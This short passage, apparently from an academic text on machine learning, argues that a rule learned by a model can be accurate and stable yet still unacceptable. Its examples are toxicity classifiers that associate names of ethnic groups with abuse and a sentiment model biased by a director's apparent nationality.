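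A rule can also be accurate and stable but still unacceptable. Wang and Culotta describe models that link the names of ethnic groups to abusive comments because those groups are often the targets of abuse. Such a model may wrongly flag harmless comments that mention those groups. Schwartz and Stanovsky, who otherwise defend learning what is usually true, make an exception for social biases like this one. The same objection would apply to a sentiment model that rated a review as more negative because the director's name suggested a particular nationality, even if critics were harsher on films from that country.
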